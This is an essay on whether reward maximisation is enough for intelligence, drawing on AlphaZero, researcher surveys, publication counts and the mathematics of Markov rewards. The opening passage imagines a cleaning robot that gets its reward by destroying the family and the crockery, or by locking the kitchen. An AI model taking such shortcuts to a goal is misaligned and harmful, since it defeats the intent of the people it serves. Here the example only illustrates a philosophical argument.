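Agents may also find shortcuts. Glukhov denies that a cleaning robot would have to learn to talk to children, because it could keep the kitchen clean by destroying the crockery, the pets and the family. Such a robot would be dangerous, but this is a weaker objection to the hypothesis, because a robot that could outwit a whole family would be very intelligent. The robot could instead clean the kitchen once, lock the door and throw away the key. This simpler shortcut is a stronger objection, because a kitchen can only get so clean, and an agent that can easily reach that limit has no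 use for further abilities.

Pebbles have no such limit, so better technology could always bring in more. Even so, what the best collector would do depends on how much it values the future. Suppose it can pick up 100 pebbles a day by hand, or spend a year collecting none while it builds a quarry that will then yield 10,000 a day. At a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, the two plans have these returns:

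by hand: 100 / (1 − 0.99) = 10,000

quarry: 0.99³⁶⁵ × 10,000 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 25,500

A perfect maximiser would build the quarry. At γ = 0.98, however, picking by hand is worth 5,000 and the quarry only about 300, so the maximiser would stay on the beach for ever and need no engineering. Silver and colleagues may be right to expect intelligence to emerge under many different reward signals, but the same reward can require very different abilities depending on the discount rate.

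### What the game-playing programs showed

The main evidence that trial and error can produce such abilities comes from games. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent received screen images as input and changes in the score as reward. The same algorithm, trained from scratch on each of 49 games, reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Silver and colleagues note that such agents learned aspects of object recognition, navigation and motor control without a separate reward for each.

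In 2017 DeepMind went further with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it worked. A neural network, which starts with random settings, looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, its forecast of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried. It then favours the moves that the simulations visited most. At the end of the game, the result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the network to reduce an error for each position, which, apart from a term that keeps the network's settings small, is:

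error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here π is the probability that the search gives each move, and the sum runs over all moves. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part of the error is 0.8² = 0.64. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. So the network learns which positions tend to win from the reward, and which moves to consider from the search. The improved network then makes the next search better.

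After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. It had rediscovered standard corner sequences and ideas such as influence and territory, and had come to prefer some new sequences. But it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up early. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that reward can take a learner further than imitation can.

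AlphaZero used nearly the same algorithm for three games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it won 155 of its 1,000 chess games against the champion program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against another champion program, Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

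These programs had more than a reward to work with. Roitblat points out that AlphaZero never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that it couldn't pile the stones into heaps. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that they gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. Its input had the same grid shape as the board. For chess, it chose among 4,672 possible moves, with the illegal ones ruled out in advance.

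Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. A larger version that trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185, but only 3,055 when Silver and colleagues had its network play without looking ahead. On this scale, a 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program. The network had still learned a great deal, since on its own it was nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion.

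Glukhov compares AlphaZero to a set of matchboxes that can learn hexapawn, a tiny game with six pawns, by tracking which moves tend to win. On this view, the two differ only in degree. I think that underrates AlphaZero, because matchboxes can't look ahead or apply what they learn in one position to another.

Some of the built-in knowledge also proved unnecessary. MuZero, a successor that DeepMind announced in 2019, learned its own model for predicting the consequences of moves and matched AlphaZero at all three games.

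Other advantages are harder to reproduce outside games. One side always wins in Go, so even when two copies of a program play at random, the learner gets useful rewards from the start. Its opponent also improves as fast as it does, because the two are copies. A kitchen robot that moves at random will probably never clean a plate, and so never be rewarded for it. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes its method as most directly applicable to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole board.

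Mistakes in a simulated game also do no harm. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to match that. A physical robot can't practise on that scale without breaking things, and Glukhov finds it absurd to expect one to learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

The researchers trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, so although the algorithm was general, the program that had learned chess couldn't play shogi. *Reward is enough* predicts a different sort of generality, in which a single agent pursuing a single reward acquires many kinds of ability. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are "far narrower in scope" than the environments that animals face. The programs show that a reward without instructions can produce a whole set of skills within one game, but they provide little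 evidence about how far this extends to open-ended environments.

### Would a learner find these abilities?

Even if a perfect reward maximiser would have to be intelligent, a learner might never become one. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent that can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its reward must ultimately acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly demands. But the agent may not be able to keep improving. At γ = 0.99, the pebble collector would do best to build a quarry. A learner that changes its behaviour a little at a time will find that it collects 100 fewer pebbles each day it digs. It may well go back to the beach after a week, without ever finding out that the quarry would have yielded more.

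The 2015 Atari agent had this kind of trouble with *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb ladders, jump across gaps and avoid a skull to reach the first key. The game rewards those skills, but the agent scored zero because it almost never reached a reward by chance. Later agents did much better, some of them with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

Roitblat argues more generally that rewards can select among alternatives but "cannot create those alternatives". A mouse in a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. The claim is too strong if it means that RL can't produce anything new, since AlphaGo Zero combined the individual moves its designers supplied into new corner sequences. But it is right about the basic actions and the form of the input. The designers fixed these, so no amount of reward could have led AlphaZero to suggest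 playing a different game.

Silver and colleagues consider whether reward provides too little information to learn from, and answer that an agent can also use other information. It can learn to predict what it will observe and use the predictions to plan, or it can watch what others do. It can also learn which situations usually lead to reward and treat reaching them as progress, though this helps only once it has received some reward.

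This is a sensible answer, but it changes what "enough" means. An agent that learns mostly from prediction and from watching others still has reward as its goal, but most of what it knows no longer comes from reward. The McGill slides on the paper by Silver and colleagues have a subtitle that fits this version better: "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough".

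## What do researchers say and assume about intelligence?

*Reward is enough* had four authors, and its fame doesn't show how many other researchers agree with it. Claim (d), that deep RL's success changed researchers' idea of intelligence, is about the whole field. Testing it requires finding out what researchers say they mean by intelligence when asked, what RL researchers assume in their work, and what the field publishes and measures.

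### What researchers say when asked

The most detailed survey is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), which received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Another 86 people started but didn't finish, and many of them stopped just as the questions about intelligence began.

Højer and colleagues advertised their survey on Bluesky and LinkedIn, on mailing lists for machine learning, linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience, and among research groups they knew. The largest groups of respondents worked on natural language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics, and about four in five worked in academia. The IT University of Copenhagen's invitation had a title that began *What do we even mean by 'intelligence'* and went on to mention ChatGPT, so it may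 have attracted people with strong views about language models.

The researchers drew up ten criteria of intelligence, starting from Legg and Hutter's 2007 collection of definitions, and gave each a short explanation. Respondents ticked every criterion relevant to their own use of the word, then every one they thought current language models lacked.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
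|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Højer and colleagues ran a survey in which goal achievement ranked eighth of the ten options respondents could tick, and reward was not among them. The options also included language understanding, creativity and consciousness, which they left undefined. Language understanding scored 57% and creativity 56%, just ahead of goal achievement.

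This survey result counts less against the goal-based view than it seems to, because the survey's explanation of goal achievement was "accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks". The chess computer Deep Blue fits that description quite well. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success in a wide range of environments, so a respondent who agreed with them might have left goal achievement blank and ticked generalisation and adaptability instead.

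Most respondents (71%) disagreed that current language models are intelligent, and 29% agreed. Yet only 32% listed goal achievement among the things the models lack, so at least 39% disagreed that the models are intelligent without listing this. Some of these people may just have been reluctant to tick boxes, but many probably think that intelligence takes more than reaching goals. Respondents were also slightly less willing to apply the word "intelligent" to autonomous agents built on language models than to chatbots, although the agents are closer to the goal-seeking systems that RL describes. Agents have improved a great deal since January 2025, so opinions of them may have changed.

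The survey also allows a crude comparison of generations, because the students in it entered research after deep RL's rise, while many of the senior researchers trained before it. Højer and colleagues found no significant difference between career stages in how often respondents ticked goal achievement. Students might be expected to tick it more often if deep RL had changed what researchers mean by intelligence. They ticked interaction with an environment, which is central to RL, less often than other respondents. However, the comparison could miss a change in views if senior researchers changed their minds too.

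Legg and Hutter's older collection of definitions allows another rough comparison. Half of its definitions from AI researchers mention goals, and 55% of the respondents in the new survey ticked goal achievement. The groups differ, and ticking a box is easier than thinking of a criterion unprompted, so the figures can't establish a trend. But they show no sign of a large shift towards goals.

None of this reveals much about RL researchers in particular. Højer and colleagues did not list RL as a research area, so RL researchers had to choose "machine learning", "artificial intelligence" or "other". In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found that about 6% of papers at five major AI conferences concern RL. At that rate, the 303 respondents would include about 18 RL researchers, and the true number is probably lower because so many respondents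 were linguists and neuroscientists. Even if all 18 had equated intelligence with reward maximisation, the results would not have changed noticeably.

### Earlier surveys

An earlier survey drew 567 responses and led to the 2020 debate in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* to which Crosby and Shevlin contributed. In *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Monett and Lewis (2018) present the survey's preliminary results as the opinions of "a cross sector of professionals". They hoped that a shared definition would help researchers explain the field to journalists, investors and governments. In the invitation, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, Lewis asked recipients to forward it to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested. If 6% of the respondents worked on RL, that would be 34 people, but the invitation was so open that the number could easily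 be much smaller. Monett and Lewis then co-edited the journal's debate, which started from Wang's definition of intelligence as a form of adaptation.

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) studied the related question of how researchers define AI, rather than intelligence. They used Russell and Norvig's four approaches, and called the two rational ones "ideal". In a 2019 survey of 86 AI researchers, 65% preferred one of the two ideal definitions, which were systems that act "to achieve specific goals" and programming that "learns and adapts". Krafft and colleagues emphasise the combined figure, which could conceal a strong preference for either definition.

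They also cite a 2003 study in which Latanya Sweeney classified 996 works from the bibliography of Russell and Norvig's textbook and put 987 of them in the two ideal categories. The sample is hardly neutral, since the textbook organises AI around the rational agent. Still, the result shows that the preference for rational performance over human likeness was well established ten years before deep RL.

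*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports a poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013, just before RL's rise. They asked experts about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They described the machines this way partly because they were unsure whether intelligence could be measured on a single scale. They also asked which research approaches would contribute most to such machines. According to the results posted by PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, 47.9% of the 170 respondents chose cognitive science, 42.0% integrated cognitive architectures and 39.6% artificial neural networks. The list also included swarm intelligence and Bayesian nets, but not RL.

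A pollster today would probably include RL. That would be a real change in claim (b), about what produces intelligence, but not in claim (a), about what intelligence is.

### Three dogmas

Because the surveys include so few RL researchers, accounts from within the subfield matter more. Abel and colleagues present *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* as a reflection on their own field's assumptions.

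"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" calls the first dogma the "environment spotlight", the field's focus on modelling environments rather than agents. The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the current state contains everything needed to predict what comes next. There is no standard model of an agent. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the return from taking each action in each state, describes only one way an agent could work.

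In an MDP, an agent is mainly a way of producing a good policy. A gigantic look-up table and a small program that plans are equally good solutions if they earn the same return, but anyone who wants to understand intelligence will care about the difference. Abel and colleagues complain that RL lacks a general way to study how an agent's body, its limited resources or the boundary between it and its environment affect what it can do. They want researchers to build a standard model of the agent, with help from psychology, biology and philosophy.

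The second dogma is that learning means finding a solution. A program learning backgammon or Go plays a huge number of games until it plays well enough, and then it can stop learning. The mathematics encourages this view, because every MDP has at least one optimal policy. But if the kitchen robot learned one kitchen perfectly and then stopped learning, it would struggle as soon as the family moved house. Abel and colleagues would rather treat learning as continual adaptation, in which an agent keeps improving and there may be no final answer.

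The second dogma is probably the furthest of the three from what other researchers mean by intelligence, given that 83% of the respondents to Højer and colleagues' survey ticked adaptability. But RL researchers could abandon it and remain just as committed to reward, because a robot that goes on learning in each new kitchen can still be trying to maximise its return. Abel and colleagues even quote Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard RL textbook, in which an agent "is always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives", whether or not it ever reaches the maximum.

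Only the third dogma, the reward hypothesis, bears directly on equating intelligence with reward. Abel and colleagues say it is "not deserving of the title 'dogma' at all", because Sutton stated it openly as a hypothesis and it led to many of RL's best results. They object that researchers often presuppose it, much as computer scientists presuppose the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Anyone who writes a goal as a Markov reward also accepts five conditions on preferences, often without noticing. Abel and colleagues want researchers to drop the first two dogmas. On the third, they want researchers to keep using rewards but also consider other ways of describing goals, such as logical statements or constraints.

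The paper by Abel and colleagues is limited evidence of narrowing. It supports its account of the field with well-known examples rather than a count of how often RL papers make these assumptions. Some of its references are also evidence against narrowing. It traces continual RL, which already treats learning as endless, back to 1994. The assumptions are also older than deep RL, which inherited them. MDPs date from the 1950s, and learning programs were mastering backgammon by the 1990s.

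They argue that RL is a good candidate for "a complete paradigm for the science of intelligent ...", provided that it becomes the study of agents in general, with reward maximisers as an important special case. They also do not want AI researchers to rely less on RL. Their proposal would broaden RL, but a critic who thinks that RL already has too much influence over the study of intelligence might consider the broader version worse than the narrow one.

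Other RL researchers have also joined the debate over definitions. Peter Stone, known for applying RL to robot football, responded to Wang in 2020 with the commentary *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*. The title alone doesn't settle what Stone thinks of the reward view, since a definition can be broader than Wang's and still be about reward. But one would not expect that title from a researcher in a field that had quietly agreed on a narrow definition.

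### What researchers publish

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) provides the best evidence that deep RL changed the direction of research. For *MIT Technology Review*, Hao tracked the words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of arXiv, a public archive of preprints, from 1993 to November 2018. Mentions of RL rose rapidly in the last few years of that period. Hao attributes this to AlphaGo's victory over the European Go champion in October 2015 (the article mistakenly says the world champion). The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that before then, supervised-learning researchers "would make fun of the reinforcement-learning people".

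So an impressive result probably drew many researchers to RL, but this was only the third of the shifts Hao found. The largest was the move from hand-written rules to machine learning in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when words such as "logic", "rule" and "constraint" became much rarer. If the decline of McCarthy's logical approach narrowed AI, most of that narrowing happened before deep RL existed.

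Khanbayov and Kurban cover the following years, using topics extracted from 80,814 papers at five conferences: ACL for language, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning. RL's share of these papers rose only slightly, from 5.6% in 2017 to 6.1% in 2025. The number of RL papers grew from about 138 to 1,202, but the total grew from 2,445 to 19,800. At its 2017 share, RL would have had about 1,120 papers in 2025, about 80 fewer than it did.

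The share is higher at the machine learning conferences. In 2025, RL accounted for 505 of 5,286 papers at NeurIPS (9.6%) and 326 of 3,703 at ICLR (8.8%). These figures depend on software that picks out keywords, but labels chosen by authors give a similar result. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists 654 papers at ICLR 2024 with RL as their primary area. The conference had 7,404 papers with open reviews that year, according to *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024), so RL's share was also about 8.8%.

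A topic with a share this size can be the largest in the field. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025), in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, call RL and robotics together the dominant and fastest-growing field at that conference. They compare only 2024 and 2025 and count robotics with RL, so their result is compatible with a nearly flat share for RL since 2017.

These counts also start too late. By 2017 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, and *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) ranks "reinforcement learning" second among the top 20 ICLR keywords for 2018, behind "deep learning". Hao's data include the years before deep RL, but they come from different papers and record any mention of RL in an abstract, so nobody can simply join the two series. No good count covers the same venues by the same method before and after the rise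 of deep RL, and none records what authors believed about intelligence.

Language models are the topic most likely to have crowded out others recently. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025, nearly a fifth of the total. At ACL, older lines of work such as coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same thing) and discourse parsing levelled off or shrank in absolute terms, even as the conference grew. Such a loss would count as evidence of narrowing, but RL did not cause it. Some of RL's recent growth may even be a result of the growth in language model research, because researchers now use RL to train language models, as Khanbayov and Kurban suggest.

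*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) likewise found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening. It found that researchers in private companies specialised in data-intensive deep learning, not RL, and that their work was less varied and more influential than academics' work. Deep RL is part of deep learning, so it may have contributed to this narrowing, but training a network to label photographs, for example, does not mean treating intelligence as reward maximisation.

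### How laboratories define general intelligence

The companies that build the most capable systems define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, but seldom define intelligence itself. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Højer and colleagues also mention a 2024 news report that OpenAI and Microsoft had tied AGI to a level of profit. Of these definitions, this contractual threshold comes closest to a reward, though it isn't meant as a theory of the mind.

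Legg's later work is a particularly good test, because he helped to define intelligence by reward in 2007. In the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind rank systems by the range of tasks they can do and by how well they do them compared with skilled adults. The ranking considers what systems can do, not how they do it, and a system needs no reward to qualify. Legg may still hold the earlier definition, since a practical measure can differ from a theoretical ideal, but he evidently did not think the reward equation was suitable for ranking systems.

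*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes back to psychology for its definition. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard and tests AI systems on ten broad kinds of ability, including reasoning, memory and perception. Silver and colleagues had hoped to replace this approach of starting from separate abilities, whereas a definition based on reward would need only one score, the return. The paper's 33 authors range from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to Gary Marcus, one of its most persistent critics.

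The definitions of AGI and related terms in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) vary even more. Mark Gubrud described systems in 1997 that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Another definition requires a body, and a third requires consciousness. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces the lack of agreement to conflicts between people's values, which more technical work would not resolve. Such varied definitions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the field has adopted a single narrow concept.

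The laboratories' definitions are also narrow because they are mostly about performance, and OpenAI's is about paid work, so understanding matters only if it helps a system do something. Legg and Hutter took much the same view. But interest in performance is much older and more widespread than belief in the importance of reward, and people who build products for customers would probably care about performance anyway.

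### Working assumptions and beliefs

An engineer who rewards a robot for walking assumes only that a number can represent good walking well enough for the purpose. Most researchers don't need a view on what intelligence is. In a survey by Højer and colleagues, only 16.2% of respondents said they aimed to create technology that was intelligent by their own standards, while 72.5% wanted to add to scientific knowledge and 58.1% to make something useful. Højer and colleagues suspect even 16.2% is too high, because people who care about intelligence are more likely to answer a survey about it.

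AI research as a whole does not equate intelligence with reward maximisation, even as a working assumption, since more than nine in ten papers at the major conferences are not about RL. Within RL, researchers commonly assume that a reward can express the task, almost by the definition of the subject. Nobody has surveyed enough RL researchers to know how many also believe that intelligence consists in maximising reward. The explicit statements of that belief, or something close to it, come from a few authors, above all Legg and Hutter in 2007 and Silver and colleagues in 2021. These authors are influential, and two of them helped to make deep RL famous, but Legg and Sutton held their views long before deep RL succeeded.

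A better survey would recruit RL researchers directly, word the goal criterion as Legg and Hutter do, and offer reward maximisation as a separate option. It would also ask respondents whether they had changed their minds, and why. Without that last question, even if a large majority chose reward maximisation, it would be unclear whether RL research had led them to that view or whether people who already held it were more likely to go into RL.

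Such a survey could still miss narrowing that doesn't depend on what researchers believe about intelligence. Suppose a doctoral student is choosing between improving an agent's score on a standard game and studying what makes an agent curious. The first project will produce a score that reviewers can compare with last year's, and the second may not. If enough students choose the game for that reason, few people will study curiosity, even if everyone in the field considers it part of intelligence.

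Topic counts are a better way to detect this, and a little of the evidence is encouraging. "Continual learning", which the second dogma is supposed to discourage, entered the top 20 ICLR keywords in 2022, the same year that "deep reinforcement learning" dropped out.

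## Can every goal be expressed as a reward?

Whether the reward hypothesis is true is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what counts as a goal and what counts as a reward. If a goal is one way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true, because a designer can reward exactly that behaviour, as with the agent that prints 7s. Skalse and Abate (2024) confirm this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Difficulties arise when several policies would satisfy the goal, or when the goal ranks policies from best to worst.

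### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

The simplest counterexample comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which Abel led before *Three Dogmas*. It has two states and two actions. The states could be a left room and a right room that a robot always alternates between, and the actions could be showing a red or a green light. The robot's designer wants a different colour in each room but doesn't mind which room gets which.

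A Markov reward can depend on the room and the colour the robot shows there, but not on what it showed before. The designer therefore has four numbers to choose: L(red) and L(green) for the left room, and R(red) and R(green) for the right. A robot that starts on the left collects a left-hand reward, then γ times a right-hand reward, and then the same pair again and again with heavier discounts. The later rounds multiply every policy's return by the same amount, so a comparison needs only the first round:

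| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Return from the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | green | yes | L(red) + γR(green) |
| green | red | yes | L(green) + γR(red) |
| red | red | no | L(red) + γR(red) |
| green | green | no | L(green) + γR(green) |

Red–green has to score higher than red–red. Both begin with L(red), so R(green) must be greater than R(red). But green–red also has to score higher than green–green, and both of those begin with L(green), so R(red) must be greater than R(green). No two numbers satisfy both conditions. Changing γ or how the robot moves between the rooms doesn't remove the contradiction. The same problem arises when the goal is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, no matter which.

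The contradiction disappears if the state also records the last colour the robot showed. The designer can then give 1 point whenever the new colour differs from the last one, and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, a robot that keeps alternating gets 0 for its first light and 1 for each later one, so its return is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. A robot that always shows the same colour has a return of 0.

So a single number can express this goal if it depends on enough information. Whoever models the problem decides what the state includes, and that decision can determine whether a goal is expressible. But each extra colour the state records doubles the number of states, so recording the last 20 multiplies it by more than a million. This growth is one reason Abel and colleagues concentrate on Markov rewards.

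They also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given set of acceptable policies or shows that none exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often and how early the policy reaches each state. Requiring one policy to have a higher return than another therefore gives a linear inequality, and standard methods can solve many of these together quickly. They tested the algorithm on batches of 200 random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every batch, some sets had no suitable reward, and sets with a suitable reward became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike.

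Random sets are a poor sample of the goals people have. Some of the failures also come from requiring all acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose the designer of the two-room robot objects only to green in both rooms. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for green ranks that policy last, but it also ranks red–red above the two mixed policies. No Markov reward can make those three policies equally good and still rank green–green last.

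### The five conditions

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did, and over lotteries that produce different histories with different probabilities. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, the histories it tends to produce are always preferable. Bowling and colleagues think a set of acceptable policies is the wrong way to describe a goal. If the goal already specifies what to do in every state, the agent has little left to work out, and on McCarthy's definition, intelligence consists of working out what to do.

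Their answer starts from the four conditions, or axioms, that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on preferences. A commuter might prefer going home by train to going by bus, and going by bus to walking.

- Completeness: the commuter can rank any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: since the train beats the bus and the bus beats walking, the train beats walking.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change their order. If there is a 30% chance that a strike will force the commuter to walk whichever ticket they hold, the train ticket is still the better one to buy.
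- Continuity: no option is infinitely better or worse than another. Suppose the bus is certain to run but the train may be cancelled, leaving the commuter to walk. If cancellation is very unlikely the train ticket is better, and if it is almost certain the bus ticket is. At some probability in between, the two are equally good.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining that chance has already decided whether the strike is on, but nobody has revealed the result. If the strike is on, the choice of ticket makes no difference, and if it is off, the train is better, so the commuter has no reason to buy the bus ticket in either case.

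Preferences that satisfy these four axioms give every history a utility, and that is already enough for one kind of reward. At each step, the designer pays the agent the change in utility:

reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Each step's reward can be set to the change in the history's utility. If a history is worth 2 after one step, 5 after two and 4 after three, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to the final utility of 4. Bowling and colleagues say the reward hypothesis holds "trivially" by this method. But the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before, which may be more than any real agent or observer can remember or compute.

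A Markov reward requires one more axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that the same step t comes before either of two histories, A and B. The axiom requires the step to multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that doesn't depend on what A and B are:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Preferences by themselves contain no numbers, so Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries. Suppose a fair coin decides each lottery, and a film seen after a ten-minute wait counts as much as one seen at once (γ = 1). In the first lottery, heads means waiting and then seeing a good film, and tails means seeing a dull film at once. In the second, the films are swapped. Each lottery offers an even chance of each film and an even chance of a wait. If the good film is worth 10 points, the dull film 4 and the wait −1, both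 lotteries are worth 6.5. For someone who discounts whatever comes after a wait, γ is below 1, and the axiom compensates by making heads more likely than tails.

Under the axiom, a step can add value and make what follows matter less, but it cannot change which future is better. Someone who wants a different dinner every night violates this, because eating fish today makes fish a worse choice tomorrow. The designer of the two-room robot also violates it by preferring green after red and red after green.

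Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal exactly when all five axioms hold, so the reward hypothesis is true only of goals that satisfy them. A version of the theorem is available in the proof checker Lean. The theorem also makes the discount, which can vary from step to step, less arbitrary than it seemed in Legg and Hutter's comparison of agents, because the discount follows from the preferences.

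The histories can also be the designer's instead of the agent's. A designer who remembers the last light can reward the two-room robot correctly even if the robot forgets it. For goals that depend on the past, the 2026 paper *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* also starts with axioms for preferences over full histories, then uses them to work out a smaller state.

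### Goals that break the axioms

Completeness fails when someone cannot compare two options. Suppose a lawyer has offers to become a judge or to run a hospice, and thinks neither is better. If the lawyer thought the jobs equally good, an extra £500 a year would be enough to make the judge's post the better choice. Often it wouldn't be, which suggests that the lawyer can't compare the jobs. A reward cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An agent that pursues the reward will treat the jobs as tied or ranked, and if they are tied, the smallest bonus will decide between them. The agent has to do something, so its choice may be acceptable, but it will be based on a comparison that the lawyer never made.

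Transitivity seems a safe assumption for one person, but groups can violate it. If three flatmates rank three films as ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This matters when developers train a system on comparisons from many people. *LEMUR* (2026) notes that some methods represent such cycles and train on them without first converting them into a single reward.

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't violate the independence axiom, though it is often thought to. Skalse and Abate observe that most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2 million, and a utility that rises more slowly as the sums get larger can represent this preference. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that many people do violate the axiom, preferring a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair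 is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires the utility of $3,000 to be more than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and the second requires it to be less.

Bowling and colleagues reply that people's behaviour differs from their goals. This answer works well if people are making a mistake, but less well if they understand the arithmetic and still care about certainty. Some cautious goals, however, are hard to defend. For example, an engineer might choose to maximise the average return minus its variance, a measure of spread. A certain 4 then scores higher than a certain 2. But a half chance of 4, and otherwise nothing, has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2. A half chance of 2 has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores 0. An agent with this goal would therefore choose a half chance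 of 2 over a half chance of 4, which is a better reason to reject the goal than to reject the axiom.

Most of the trouble risk aversion causes in RL comes from temporal γ-indifference. Suppose an agent values the square root of its total return and can either take 5 points for certain or accept a gamble with an even chance of 11 points or nothing. If it has no points so far, the safe option is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. If it has 100 points, the safe option is worth √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble about 10.27. The better choice depends on the points already earned, so a Markov reward can't express the goal unless the state includes the running total.

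Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If two Markov rewards rank every sequence of states and actions the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. The return from one Markov reward therefore can't be the logarithm of the return from another, or any of the other functions of it that economists commonly use to model risk aversion. The limit on γ hardly matters, since RL researchers typically use 0.9 or more.

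Limits on averages break independence. Suppose a factory wants as much profit as possible while keeping its expected pollution at or below 10 units. Plan A has a profit of 5 and pollution of 10, while plan B has a profit of 8 and pollution of 12, so the factory must choose A. Now mix each plan equally with a third plan that has a profit of 1 and no pollution. The mixture with A has an expected profit of 3 and pollution of 5, while the mixture with B has an expected profit of 4.5 and pollution of 6. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the factory now chooses the one with B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such goals can also break continuity.

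An absolute priority, such as minimising the risk of death before considering any other gain, violates continuity but not independence. Suppose a risky plan gains 100 points if nobody dies but has a small probability of killing someone, while a safe plan gains nothing. If that probability is 1%, a penalty of just over 9,900 points for a death makes the safe plan better. If it is one in a million, the penalty has to be about 100 million. Whatever finite penalty the designer chooses, the agent will prefer the risky plan when the probability of a death is low enough.

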